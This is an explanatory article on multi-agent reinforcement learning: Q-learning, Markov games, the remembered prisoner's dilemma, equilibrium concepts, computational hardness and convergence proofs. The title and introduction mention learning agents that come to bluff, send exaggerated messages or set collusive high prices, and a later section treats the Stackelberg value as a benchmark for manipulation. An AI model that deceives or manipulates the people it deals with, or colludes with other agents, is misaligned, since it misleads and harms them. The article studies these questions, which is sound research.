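# Learning agents in a shared Markov decision process: what they converge to, and how deceptive behaviour can arise unplanned

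## What changes when a second learner enters a Markov decision process?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward after it acts, and shifts towards actions that have led to high rewards. Multi-agent reinforcement learning deals with several such agents in one environment, such as two pricing programs that sell to the same customers or two programs that play poker against each other. Researchers in the field want to know whether the agents' behaviour settles and, if so, on what. They also need to explain why some agents have learned to set high prices, bluff or send exaggerated messages when no one programmed them to.

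Both problems arise because the second learner is part of the first learner's environment and keeps changing its behaviour, partly in response to the first. A lone learner's environment, by contrast, stays the same while it learns.

### A single learner

The usual model for a lone agent is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $P(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. Chen and colleagues also assume that the process is stationary, i.e. that $P$ and $r$ never change over time, and this turns out to be the most important assumption.

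The discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards, multiplying a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward loses half its weight in a little under seven steps, and a reward of 1 at every step forever has a total value of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value in a state is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on if it follows the policy. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is slightly different: it is the expected discounted reward of taking action $a$ now, whatever the policy recommends, and following the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

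$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

An action's Q-value is its immediate reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in the state it leads to. An agent with a correct table of Q-values only has to look up its current state and take the action with the highest value.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, is a way to fill in that table without knowing $P$ or $r$. The agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, observes a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$, and adjusts one entry:

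$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much a new observation changes the old estimate. Each update changes only the entry for the action just taken, so an agent that always takes the action that currently looks best may never discover that another was better. It therefore has to explore, trying actions that look inferior to learn their value. Under the common $\varepsilon$-greedy rule, the agent takes the action with the highest entry with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and picks an action at random with probability $\varepsilon$.

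The right-hand side of the Bellman equation takes any table of guesses and returns a revised one. Chen and colleagues show that when two different tables are revised this way, the largest gap between them shrinks to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Both revised tables contain the same rewards, which cancel, so only the discounted future differs. Revision leaves the correct table unchanged, so each pass moves a wrong table closer to it, and no second table can also be correct. Q-learning replaces the exact pass with noisy samples, one entry at a time. The noise averages out if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and blends in new observations slowly enough, with a learning rate that declines over time.

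### Adding a player

Shapley (1953) introduced the multi-agent model in *Stochastic Games*, four years before MDPs appeared in 1957. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. Computer scientists mostly learned of it through Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, so it has two names, stochastic game and Markov game. Littman originally saw Markov games as a generalisation of MDPs, but later, in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, described MDPs as the restricted case in which only one player has choices to make.

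A Markov game has a set of states and a set of actions for each agent. In every round, all agents act, and the next state depends on the current state and everyone's actions. Each agent has its own reward function, which also depends on everyone's actions. In the two-player case, player 1's reward is $r_1(s,a,b)$ and the transition rule is $P(s'|s,a,b)$, where $a$ is player 1's action and $b$ is player 2's.

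Suppose that player 2 follows a fixed policy $\pi_2(b|s)$. Player 1 can then average player 2 out:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \sum_b \pi_2(b|s)\, r_1(s,a,b), \qquad \tilde P(s'|s,a) = \sum_b \pi_2(b|s)\, P(s'|s,a,b)$$

If player 2's policy $\pi_2$ is fixed, player 2 is effectively part of the environment. Player 1 then faces an ordinary MDP with rewards $\tilde r$ and transition probabilities $\tilde P$, and Q-learning keeps all its usual guarantees. This holds whether player 2 acts randomly or cleverly. But if player 2 is learning, $\pi_2$ changes from round to round, and $\tilde r$ and $\tilde P$ change with it, even though the rules of the game stay the same.

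### A small game to work with

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard small case. Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 (the temptation payoff) and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, a player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, yet two defectors each get less than two cooperators would. The players repeat the game indefinitely with a discount factor of 0.9.

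This becomes a Markov game if each player remembers only the last round. The four states are DD, DC, CD and CC, with the player's own action written first. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, so each player has $2^4 = 16$ policies and the two together have $16^2 = 256$ pairs. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, study Q-learners in this setting with general payoffs. One round of memory is a severe limit, but it keeps the game small enough to inspect. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) gives the number of policies for a memory of $n$ rounds as $2^{2^{2n}}$, so remembering a second round raises the number from 16 to 65,536.

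Three of the sixteen matter most, because they are the ones that can form a stable pair with a copy of themselves.

| Policy | after DD | after DC | after CD | after CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-Defect | D | D | D | D |
| Grim Trigger | D | D | D | C |
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | C | D | D | C |

All-Defect defects regardless of past play. Grim Trigger cooperates only after mutual cooperation, so a single defection by either side ends cooperation for good, unless someone deviates from the policy. Win-Stay-Lose-Shift repeats its last action if that action earned 3 or 4 and switches if it earned 0 or 1. If both players use it, one defection leads to one round of mutual defection, which both count as a loss, so both return to cooperation.

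Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, solve the Bellman equation for each of the sixteen policies playing against a copy of itself. With the payoffs above, their formulas give these values for a player's next move when both players have just cooperated.

| Opponent's fixed policy | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
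|---|---|---|
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | 30 | 29.2 |
| Grim Trigger | 30 | 13 |
| All-Defect | 9 | 10 |

The entries are easy to check by hand. Against Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, steady cooperation earns 3 per round for ever, which is worth 30. A defection earns 4 at once, then 1 in the round of mutual defection, then 3 per round again: $4 + 0.9 \times 1 + 0.81 \times 30 = 29.2$. Against All-Defect, cooperating earns 0 now and, with defection from then on, 1 per round afterwards, which comes to $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. (Meylahn and Schäfer multiply all rewards by one minus the discount factor, so on their scale 30 becomes 3 and 9 becomes 0.9. Nothing else changes.)

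The same move in the same state is worth 30 or 9, depending on the opponent's strategy, which is not part of the state. If the opponent switches from Win-Stay-Lose-Shift to All-Defect, a learner's correct value table immediately becomes badly wrong.

### What the drift does to a learner

It's worth following that learner for a few rounds. Give it the correct table against Win-Stay-Lose-Shift and a learning rate of 0.1, and switch exploration off to keep the arithmetic clean. The players have just cooperated, and the opponent has just changed to All-Defect. The learner cooperates, earns 0, and lands in state CD, where its best entry is 28. Its entry for cooperating after mutual cooperation falls from 30 to

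$$0.9 \times 30 + 0.1 \times (0 + 0.9 \times 28) = 29.52$$

The true value of cooperating after CC is now 9, but its entry stays at 29.52. Q-learning updates only the entries it visits, and CC never recurs because an All-Defect opponent never cooperates. The learner still visits DD and CD, and the entries for those states fall. The higher-valued action switches between cooperation and defection several times before the learner settles on defecting in both states. In the two unvisited states it keeps its old choices, defecting after DC and cooperating after CC. The resulting policy is Grim Trigger. The learner looks like an agent that is willing to cooperate but never forgives a defection, though it reached this policy because half of its table is out of date.

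Exploration corrects this slowly. If both players explore at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each takes its inferior action in 5% of rounds, so two habitual defectors both cooperate about once in 400 rounds. One such round would push the stale entry below the entry for defecting, at least temporarily.

The general trouble shows up in the contraction argument. Let $e_k$ be the largest error in the learner's table after $k$ exact passes, and let $d_k$ be the distance that the correct table itself moves between one pass and the next. Then

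$$e_{k+1} \le \gamma\, e_k + d_k$$

When the opponent is fixed, $d_k$ is zero and the error shrinks towards zero. If the opponent switches from Win-Stay-Lose-Shift to All-Defect, the correct table changes by as much as 21 in some entries, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ the learner needs 29 full passes to bring an error of that size below 1. A learning opponent may well have changed strategy again by then. The drift also doesn't average out as random noise would, because the opponent changes partly in response to what the learner has been doing.

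A second learner also means there may no longer be a single correct Q-table, as there is in a fixed environment. Each learner's table only has to be correct against the other's, and several pairs of tables can meet that condition. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) makes this point about Q-learners with memory. It follows learners with high initial Q-values as they move from always defecting, through a lose-shift policy, to Pavlov (also called Win-Stay-Lose-Shift).

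Meylahn and Schäfer observe that the state of the game and both complete Q-tables (sixteen numbers in all) still evolve together as a Markov process with fixed transition probabilities. The drift exists from one player's perspective because that player sees the last round's actions but not the other's Q-table. An outside analyst who records only which of the 256 policy pairs is in use has a milder form of the same problem, because the chance of leaving a pair depends on how close the underlying Q-values are to changing order.

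So the proof no longer applies, although learning can still succeed. Littman called the simultaneous training of two Q-learners "not mathematically justified" and warned that both agents could stop learning too early, but he also noted that other researchers had reported striking successes with it. One way to restore a proper MDP is to have the players take turns learning. In Usui and Ueda's model, player 1 learns a best policy against a fixed player 2, then player 2 learns against the now fixed player 1, and so on. Each turn is a proper MDP because the opponent's policy changes only between turns. For example, against an opponent who always cooperates, player 1 learns to defect, a policy worth 40, but its value falls to 10 once player 2 learns to defect in reply. Real learners don't take turns, so they may not settle on the same policies.

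### Learners that slow down, learners that don't, and frozen policies

The behaviour observed in such a system depends heavily on whether the agents ever stop learning. Many simulation studies let exploration decay towards zero. Surprises then become rare, the ranking of actions in each agent's table stops changing, and each agent faces an opponent that hardly changes. This allows the pair to settle on policies that the researcher can identify. Meylahn and Schäfer object that this approach sacrifices adaptability for convergence. A seller in a real market has reason to keep exploring, because demand shifts and rivals change.

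Meylahn and Schäfer instead keep both the exploration rate and the learning rate constant. Chance runs of exploratory moves keep changing which of two entries in a player's table is larger, so the players move among policy pairs for as long as the program runs. Since there is no final pair to report, Meylahn and Schäfer measure the fraction of time the players spend in each pair, not whether they converge to cooperation.

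In 1994, Littman used Q-learning to train agents in a two-player football game on a four-by-five grid. One agent trained against an opponent that moved at random and another against a second Q-learner, each for a million steps. Littman then froze their policies by switching off learning and exploration. Both agents won over 99% of their games against a random player. Against a simple hand-written player, the first won 26% and the second 76%, a difference Littman put down largely to luck. Next, he trained a new challenger against each frozen policy. Single-agent Q-learning is valid here because a frozen opponent is part of a fixed environment. Neither agent won a game against its challenger. Q-learning produces deterministic policies, and in this game every deterministic attack has a perfect defence. Agents trained with minimax-Q, Littman's variant that optimises for the worst-case opponent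 and can randomise, still won 35% and 37.5% of games against their challengers.

Some later researchers objected to stopping learning before the test, arguing that an agent that kept learning could notice that an opponent was exploiting one of its habits and drop that habit. In the retrospective, Littman concedes that separating training from testing is awkward, but still thinks it reasonable to want a learning algorithm to produce something that performs well after learning stops.

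Freezing the agents' policies also helps locate the source of a reaction. If two frozen Win-Stay-Lose-Shift players have been cooperating and one is forced to defect once, both defect in the next round and cooperate again in the round after that. Neither player is learning, so the retaliation must already be in their stored policies. If they had still been learning, the same dip in cooperation could have come from Q-values adjusting to one bad round.

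## What does game theory predict the players will do?

Game theorists usually predict what players will do without modelling how they learn. They look for an equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no player would gain by changing only their own policy, and predict that play will end up there if it settles at all. The prediction is most precise when two players have exactly opposed interests.

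### When one player's gain is the other's loss

In a two-player zero-sum game, every reward to player 1 is an equal loss to player 2. Suppose first that they play a single round. Player 1 chooses probabilities for its actions that maximize its worst-case expected reward, and player 2 chooses probabilities that minimize the highest expected reward player 1 can get. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that these two expected rewards are equal, and this amount is called the value of the game.

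Shapley carried this over to Markov games by treating each state as a one-round game whose payoffs include the future:

$$V(s) = \operatorname{val}\Big[\, r(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a,b)\, V(s') \,\Big]$$

The bracketed expression is a table with one entry for each pair of actions, and "val" is the minimax value of that table. This is the Bellman equation with "val" in place of the maximum.

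Suppose a pursuer and an evader each pick one of two doors. If they pick the same door, the pursuer wins 1 from the evader and the game ends. Otherwise, neither player gains anything and they play again, with a discount factor of 0.9. A match is worth 1 to the pursuer and a mismatch is worth $0.9V$, where $V$ is the value of the game to the pursuer. Both players do best to pick each door half the time, so $V = (1 + 0.9V)/2$, which gives $V \approx 0.91$. Starting from a guess of 0 and repeatedly applying the right-hand side also leads to this value, through 0.5, 0.725, 0.826, 0.872 and so on. A pursuer that always picked the left door would earn nothing from an evader that had noticed, and Littman's frozen football players had the same weakness.

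Repeated application converges to one correct table in every game of this kind. Sorin, in *Discounted Stochastic Games*, derives this from two properties of "val". Raising the guesses about the future never lowers the result, and raising them all by the same amount raises the result by no more than that amount. With discounting, these properties produce the same contraction as for a single learner. Sorin also shows that a player whose choice in each state's one-round game is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal loses at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ over the whole game.

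A player may still have several optimal policies, but any of player 1's paired with any of player 2's gives the same value, so neither has to guess which one the other has chosen.

### Markov perfect equilibrium

Most games aren't zero-sum. Two shops, for instance, both lose from a price war. The standard prediction for such games is a Markov perfect equilibrium, a set of policies that depend only on the current state, each a best response to the others from every state. Write $\pi_i$ for player $i$'s policy and $\pi_{-i}$ for everyone else's. The condition is

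$$V_i^{(\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i})}(s) \;\ge\; V_i^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i})}(s)$$

for every player $i$, every state $s$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i'$. "Every state" includes states that the players never reach if they follow their policies, so a threat counts only if carrying it out would be a best response when the time came. The alternatives need not include policies with longer memories, because in the MDP that player $i$ faces against fixed opponents of this kind, some policy that depends only on the state is already optimal.

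In 1964, Fink, in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, and Takahashi separately proved that such an equilibrium exists for any number of players with arbitrary rewards. Fink's motivating example was firms that compete for a market period after period.

Shapley's contraction argument doesn't work for general-sum games. A one-round general-sum game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, and a tiny change in the rewards can eliminate one, so no function from rewards to equilibrium payoffs is as smooth as "val". Sorin's proof instead starts from an arbitrary set of policies, one for each player, and computes each player's value in each state. It uses those values as the future payoffs in a one-round game at each state, then finds all the best replies to the original policies in those games. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of policies is among its own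 best replies, which makes it an equilibrium. The theorem doesn't give a way to find that equilibrium, and there may be others.

*Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (D'Andrea and Light, 2026) gives a small investment game as an example. Two players share a state that is either low or high. Each earns 1 per round in the high state and nothing in the low state. Investing costs a player 0.5. From the low state, the chance of moving up is 1/3 if one player invests, 2/3 if both do and zero if neither does. A high state stays high with probability 3/4 whatever the players do, so nobody invests there. With a discount factor of 0.8, a player in the low state gains by investing exactly when the other invests with probability below 1/2. Solving the value equations gives these discounted totals, starting from the low state.

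| Behaviour in the low state | Player 1 | Player 2 | Markov perfect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only player 1 invests | 0.5 | 2 | yes |
| Only player 2 invests | 2 | 0.5 | yes |
| Each invests half the time | 1.25 | 1.25 | yes |
| Both always invest | 1.79 | 1.79 | no |
| Neither invests | 0 | 0 | no |

Both players would prefer the fourth row to the third, but if both always invested, either could raise its total to 2 by stopping. The players also disagree about which of the first two rows is better, and the definition gives no basis for choosing between them.

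Some games have no deterministic equilibrium of this kind, even when the players never move at the same time. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) cites an example by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman in which each player controls one state and has two actions there, but the only stationary equilibrium requires randomising. Two Q-learners that always take the highest-valued action can't settle on it.

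### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

So far each player has randomised independently. Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium drops that requirement. Imagine a mediator who draws a pair of actions $(a,b)$ from a known distribution $\sigma$ and privately tells each player its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player, having heard its recommendation, expects to gain by doing something else. For player 1, with one-round reward $u_1$, this means that for every recommended action $a$ and every alternative $a'$,

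$$\sum_b \sigma(a,b)\,\big[u_1(a,b) - u_1(a',b)\big] \ge 0$$

Suppose two players each choose between the same two actions, and each earns 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. It is an equilibrium for each player to choose independently at random with equal probability, but then their choices match half the time. If a mediator tosses a coin and tells each player which action to take, both earn 1 every time and neither has a reason to disobey. Players who react to the same history of play can become correlated without a mediator.

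A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) demands less still. A player must decide whether to opt out before hearing the recommendation, and if it opts out it has to play one fixed action $a'$. The condition now sums over recommendations as well:

$$\sum_{a,b} \sigma(a,b)\,\big[u_1(a,b) - u_1(a',b)\big] \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } a'$$

Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference. If the mediator picks one of the three gestures at random and recommends it to both players, and both follow it, every round is a tie. A player who opts out and always plays one gesture, such as rock, still averages zero, because the opponent shows each gesture a third of the time. So this is a CCE. But a player who has heard "rock" knows the other player heard it too and would gain by switching to paper, so it isn't a correlated equilibrium.

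Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that no-regret learners, whose average shortfall against the best fixed action in hindsight goes to zero, reach coarse correlated equilibria, though people who study learning often say they reach the stricter correlated equilibria. The two conditions are equivalent in a one-round game where each player has only two actions, because a player who commits to one action before seeing the recommendation departs from it only when it is the other action.

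In a Markov game, $\sigma$ becomes a joint policy $\pi(a,b|s)$. It is stationary if the mediator uses the same distribution whenever the players return to a state. A player who opts out must choose its own policy for all states, while the others keep following their recommendations. In a perfect CCE, no player can do better by opting out, whichever state play starts from. The weaker version requires this only on average over the game's possible starting states.

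Every Markov perfect equilibrium is also a CCE, so relaxing the conditions can only add predictions. In the investment game, however, D'Andrea and Light find that the stationary CCE have the same three pairs of investment probabilities as the Markov perfect equilibria.

### The value of open commitment

None of these concepts lets a player bind itself in advance. If one player can announce a strategy and be sure to carry it out, the other will best-respond to the announcement. The most that the first player can earn this way is its Stackelberg value:

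$$\max_{x}\; u_1\big(x, \operatorname{BR}_2(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is player 1's mixed strategy and $\operatorname{BR}_2(x)$ is player 2's best response, with ties broken in player 1's favour. One example is a game between an auditor and a supplier, with the auditor's payoff listed first.

| | Supplier complies | Supplier cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Audit** | 3, 0 | 1, −3 |
| **Skip** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |

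Without commitment, in the only equilibrium the auditor audits a quarter of the time, the supplier cheats half the time, and the auditor earns 2. If the auditor openly commits to auditing a quarter of the time, the supplier gains nothing by cheating. It complies, and the auditor earns $0.75 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 3 = 3.75$. Committing to audit every time would also secure compliance, but the auditor would earn only 3.

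The audit rate is the same as in the equilibrium. The commitment matters because without it, an auditor who expected the supplier to comply would stop auditing, and the supplier would anticipate this. In zero-sum games, by contrast, the Stackelberg value equals the minimax value, so a player neither gains nor loses by announcing a mixed strategy.

The auditor also hasn't fooled the supplier, who knows the policy exactly and responds to it correctly. This makes the Stackelberg value a useful benchmark for manipulation. If a player consistently earns more than that value against a learner, open commitment can't explain the excess.

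### Three equilibria in the remembered prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, the state records the last round, so players in a Markov perfect equilibrium can react to what the other just did.

All-Defect against itself is an equilibrium at every discount factor. Cooperating once costs a player 1 and the opponent doesn't react.

The cooperative policies depend on patience. From mutual cooperation, a single defection always gains 1 immediately, since it pays 4 where cooperation pays 3. Against Grim Trigger, the defector then earns 1 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 2 per round for ever. Cooperation is therefore a best response if

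$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma} \ge 1, \quad \text{i.e. } \gamma \ge \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Against Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, the defector loses 2 only once, in the next round, before both players return to cooperation, so the condition is $2\gamma \ge 1$, or $\gamma \ge 1/2$. With general payoffs, the threshold is the gain from defecting divided by temptation minus punishment (3 here) for the previous policy, and by reward minus punishment (2 here) for Win-Stay-Lose-Shift. These conditions are enough because a player has no reason to cooperate in the states where either policy prescribes defection.

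At $\gamma = 0.9$ all three pairs are equilibria, but by different margins. By the values in the earlier table, a player who defects after mutual cooperation loses 17 against Grim Trigger but only 0.8 against the more forgiving Win-Stay-Lose-Shift. Both are equally good predictions under the equilibrium conditions, which don't show which one learners favour.

The prediction also depends on what the modeller includes in the state. Last round's actions don't affect this round's rewards, so one could reasonably leave them out. The game then has only one state, and its only Markov perfect equilibrium is mutual defection. If the players' policies can use past actions, the same game can have several predicted outcomes.

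### The folk theorem

There are far more equilibria when players have longer memories. The folk theorem describes the payoffs these equilibria can produce. It uses each player's floor, which is the lowest average payoff the other player can force on it when it responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma the floor is 1, because a player who always defects gets at least 1. The theorem says that if players are patient enough, any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives both players more than their floors is the outcome of some equilibrium.

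For instance, suppose the players alternate between a round of mutual cooperation and a round in which only player 1 defects. Player 1 averages 3.5 and player 2 averages 1.5. If anyone departs from the schedule, both defect forever. Player 2 has the most reason to depart just before a round in which it earns 0. At a discount factor of 0.9, its remaining payoffs of 0, 3, 0, 3 and so on are then worth about 14.2, while departing is worth 10, so it keeps to the schedule. The only argument for this lopsided arrangement is that neither player gains by leaving it, and the same is true of the equilibrium with the roles swapped.

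Many outcomes can be equilibria because a punishment only has to outweigh the gain from defecting in one round. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, that gain becomes negligible compared with future payoffs, so the threat of permanent defection can support almost any schedule of play that gives both players more than permanent defection would.

The lopsided schedule fails if players recall only the last round. Player 2 could defect in the cooperative round, earn 4 instead of 3, and then cooperate while player 1 defects to punish it. That punishment round would look exactly like the scheduled round in which only player 1 defects, so player 1 would return to cooperation. Player 2 would have gained 1 without losing anything later. Meylahn and Schäfer report that with one round of memory, only the three symmetric pairs can be equilibria.

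*A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (Dutta, 1995) extended the theorem to games with changing states. The main extra condition is that the starting state must not affect which long-run average payoffs the players can achieve, or how low the others can hold any one player's average. A fishery that never recovers once emptied would violate this condition, because the loss permanently changes what players can promise or threaten. Dutta also needs a condition that makes it possible to punish one player without punishing everyone.

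The investment game shows how memory adds outcomes when there are states. Both players always investing was not Markov perfect when the state was only "low" or "high". Suppose they also remember whether anyone has skipped an investment, and the first to skip becomes the sole investor from then on. A player that keeps investing expects 1.79 from the low state. One that skips saves 0.5 now but expects only 1 in total, because it must then invest alone. Both players always investing is now an equilibrium, even at a discount factor of 0.8. The punishment is credible because having one player invest alone is one of the Markov perfect equilibria in the table.

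### Why an equilibrium can be hard to find

The number of equilibria is one problem for prediction. Another is that even a single one may take too long to find.

Computer scientists classify equilibrium problems using PPAD, a class of problems where a solution always exists but may be hard to find. In its model problem, roughly, a short program describes a huge network in which every point has at most one arrow coming in and one going out. Given a point where a path starts, the task is to find another endpoint. One must exist because the path has to end somewhere, but following the arrows could take exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast way to solve it would give a fast way to solve every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. "Fast" means in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.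 PPAD-hardness doesn't prove that no fast method exists, but most researchers doubt that one does.

Nash equilibria, in which players randomise independently, are PPAD-hard to compute even in one-round games. Linear programming finds coarse correlated equilibria (CCE) quickly in those games, but this ease does not extend to stationary CCE in games with states. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved that computing a perfect stationary CCE is PPAD-hard even with two players, a discount factor of 1/2, a fixed error tolerance, and turn-based play, where only one player acts in each state. For the weaker, non-perfect version, they proved hardness when the tolerance shrinks as the number of states grows. Their hardness result for a fixed tolerance relies on an unproven conjecture called PCP for PPAD.

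The proof relies on turn-based play. Only one player acts at a time, so there is no second action to correlate with, and each CCE amounts to a Nash equilibrium. Finding one is therefore as hard as finding the other. Daskalakis and colleagues then build circuits out of game states. The probability that a player takes a certain action in a state serves as the signal on a wire, and they choose rewards so that any equilibrium must satisfy the logic gates. Finding an equilibrium then means finding consistent signals for the whole circuit.

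In *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the hardness is an artefact of this construction by letting one player control every transition while both influence the rewards. In these games a CCE can be truly correlated and need not amount to a Nash equilibrium. The problem is still PPAD-complete, even with two actions per player, and again the result for a fixed tolerance is unconditional only for the perfect version. If the second player alone determines the rewards, the problem becomes easy, because one can find a CCE for the second player in each state and then solve an ordinary MDP for the player who controls the transitions.

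The difficulty comes from requiring the same recommendations at every visit to a state. Those recommendations determine the state's future value, which in turn determines which recommendations the players will accept. Daskalakis and colleagues note that this circularity disappears if recommendations may change from round to round. One can then cut the game off after enough rounds, solve the last round as a one-round game, and work backwards. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and a tolerance of 0.01, about 46 rounds are enough. Daskalakis and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns such a time-varying CCE without knowing the rules in advance. Its guarantee is polynomial, but the bound on the number of trial runs includes the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^{10}$, which is ten billion at $\gamma = 0.9$.

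### What hardness means for a forecast

D'Andrea and Light argue that one should not generally expect standard decentralised algorithms to converge to Markov perfect equilibria or stationary CCE, because these are hard to compute. If ordinary reinforcement learners reliably reached an approximate stationary CCE in every Markov game, within a number of rounds polynomial in the game's size, anyone could quickly solve a PPAD-hard problem by simulating the learners and reading off their policies. No known algorithm can solve such a problem efficiently.

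PPAD-hardness concerns only the worst case, so a particular pricing game may be much easier to solve than one built to imitate a circuit. It also doesn't rule out learners that reach an equilibrium very slowly. And it isn't useful for the remembered prisoner's dilemma, which has only 256 pairs of deterministic policies and whose equilibria can be found with a few lines of algebra.

The choice of equilibrium also matters. In the games that Farina and colleagues study, no-regret learning is efficient, and it produces a CCE if the players may use a shared random draw at the start to select a pair of stationary policies for the entire game. That draw links the players' actions in different states, and no single stationary recommendation rule can reproduce this link. D'Andrea and Light also use a weaker equilibrium, a "Markov Bayes" CCE, which describes the long-run mix of states and policies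 and doesn't require the policies to converge.

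## When do learners reach the predicted equilibrium?

Stationary equilibria can be hard to compute, so researchers who prove that learners reach an equilibrium restrict the kind of game, give the players more information, or accept a weaker equilibrium. They also mean different things by "reach". Sometimes the players' value estimates converge, sometimes only the record of past play does, and in a few cases the policies themselves converge.

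The review *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) cautions that many published algorithms require the players to coordinate or do heavy calculations, so they are better seen as ways to compute an equilibrium than as models of what self-interested learners would do. A proof about such an algorithm is therefore weak evidence about what two pricing programs would do if rival firms wrote them separately.

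### Zero-sum games

Littman's minimax-Q makes two changes to Q-learning. The table has an entry for each pair of actions, and the minimax value of the next state replaces the maximum:

$$Q(s,a,b) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,b) + \alpha\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{x}\min_{b'} \sum_{a'} x(a')\,Q(s',a',b')\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is a mixed strategy for the learner. The minimax value assumes the worst possible opponent, so the correct table does not change as the real opponent learns. The update is a noisy version of Shapley's equation, and the table converges under the same conditions as a single learner's, except that the players must keep trying every pair of actions. In the two-door pursuit game, the pursuer's entries approach 1 for a match and about 0.82 for a mismatch, however the evader behaves during training.

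The learner must see the opponent's actions, know that the game is zero-sum, and solve a small linear program at each update. It also can't exploit a weak opponent. Against an evader that always picks the left door, the minimax pursuer still tosses a coin and earns 0.91, although it could earn 1.

Policy gradient methods need less information. The learner stores its action probabilities and, after each episode, shifts them in the direction that raises its expected reward. It can estimate that direction from its own actions and rewards, without knowing what the opponent did. If both players learn at the same speed, their policies can cycle without settling. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2020), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this problem is solved if one player takes much smaller steps than the other. By the time the slow player's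 policy has changed noticeably, the fast player has found something close to a best response, so the slow player is in effect improving its worst-case reward. The slow player doesn't get stuck because, if play can start in every state, a policy whose worst-case reward can't be improved by any small change has the best worst-case reward of any policy in these games.

The number of episodes needed grows polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. However, the guarantee covers only the slow player. A policy picked at random from its history is, on average, close to minimax-optimal. The fast player only responds to the slow player's current policy, so its own policy may be easy to exploit. Someone also has to make the players learn at different speeds, because two rivals using the same off-the-shelf software would learn at the same speed.

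Other work gets a similar result by having each player learn at two speeds. In *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (2021), each player updates its estimates of the current action values quickly and its estimates of the states' long-run values slowly. The game at each state then looks nearly stationary between visits, and the learning converges even if a player does not know it has an opponent. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) likewise gives each player a fast and a slow estimator, and proves convergence to equilibrium from payoff feedback alone in zero-sum games and in games where all players receive the same reward.

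### Nash-Q and its conditions

The obvious extension to general rewards is to replace the minimax value with the payoff from a Nash equilibrium, as *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) does. Each player keeps a table of values over joint actions for itself and one for every other player, which it learns by watching the others' actions and rewards. At each update, the player treats the table entries at the next state as the payoffs of a one-round game, finds a Nash equilibrium of that game, and uses its own equilibrium payoff as the value of that state.

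When that game has several equilibria, the update may jump between them. The convergence proof excludes this by requiring every one-round game that arises during learning to have either a joint action that gives every player its highest possible payoff or a saddle point, which is an equilibrium at which no player would lose if the others deviated. The players must also use that joint action or saddle point in their updates.

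A single round of the prisoner's dilemma meets the conditions. If one player switched from mutual defection to cooperation, the other would earn 4 instead of 1, so mutual defection is a saddle point. The investment game doesn't meet them. In the equilibrium where only player 1 invests, player 1 would be better off if player 2 invested too, so this isn't the best outcome for both players. It isn't a saddle point either, because player 2 would lose if player 1 stopped investing. The conditions apply to the estimated tables at every stage of learning, so nobody can check them by looking at the rules of the game.

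The conditions for Nash-Q to converge seem stricter than necessary. Hu and Wellman tested it on two grid games whose one-round games violated the conditions. Learning always converged in the grid with a single set of equilibrium Q-values, but sometimes failed to converge in the grid with three sets. They also report that the agents reached a jointly optimal path more often with Nash-Q than with single-agent Q-learning, and that both agents did better even when only one of them used Nash-Q.

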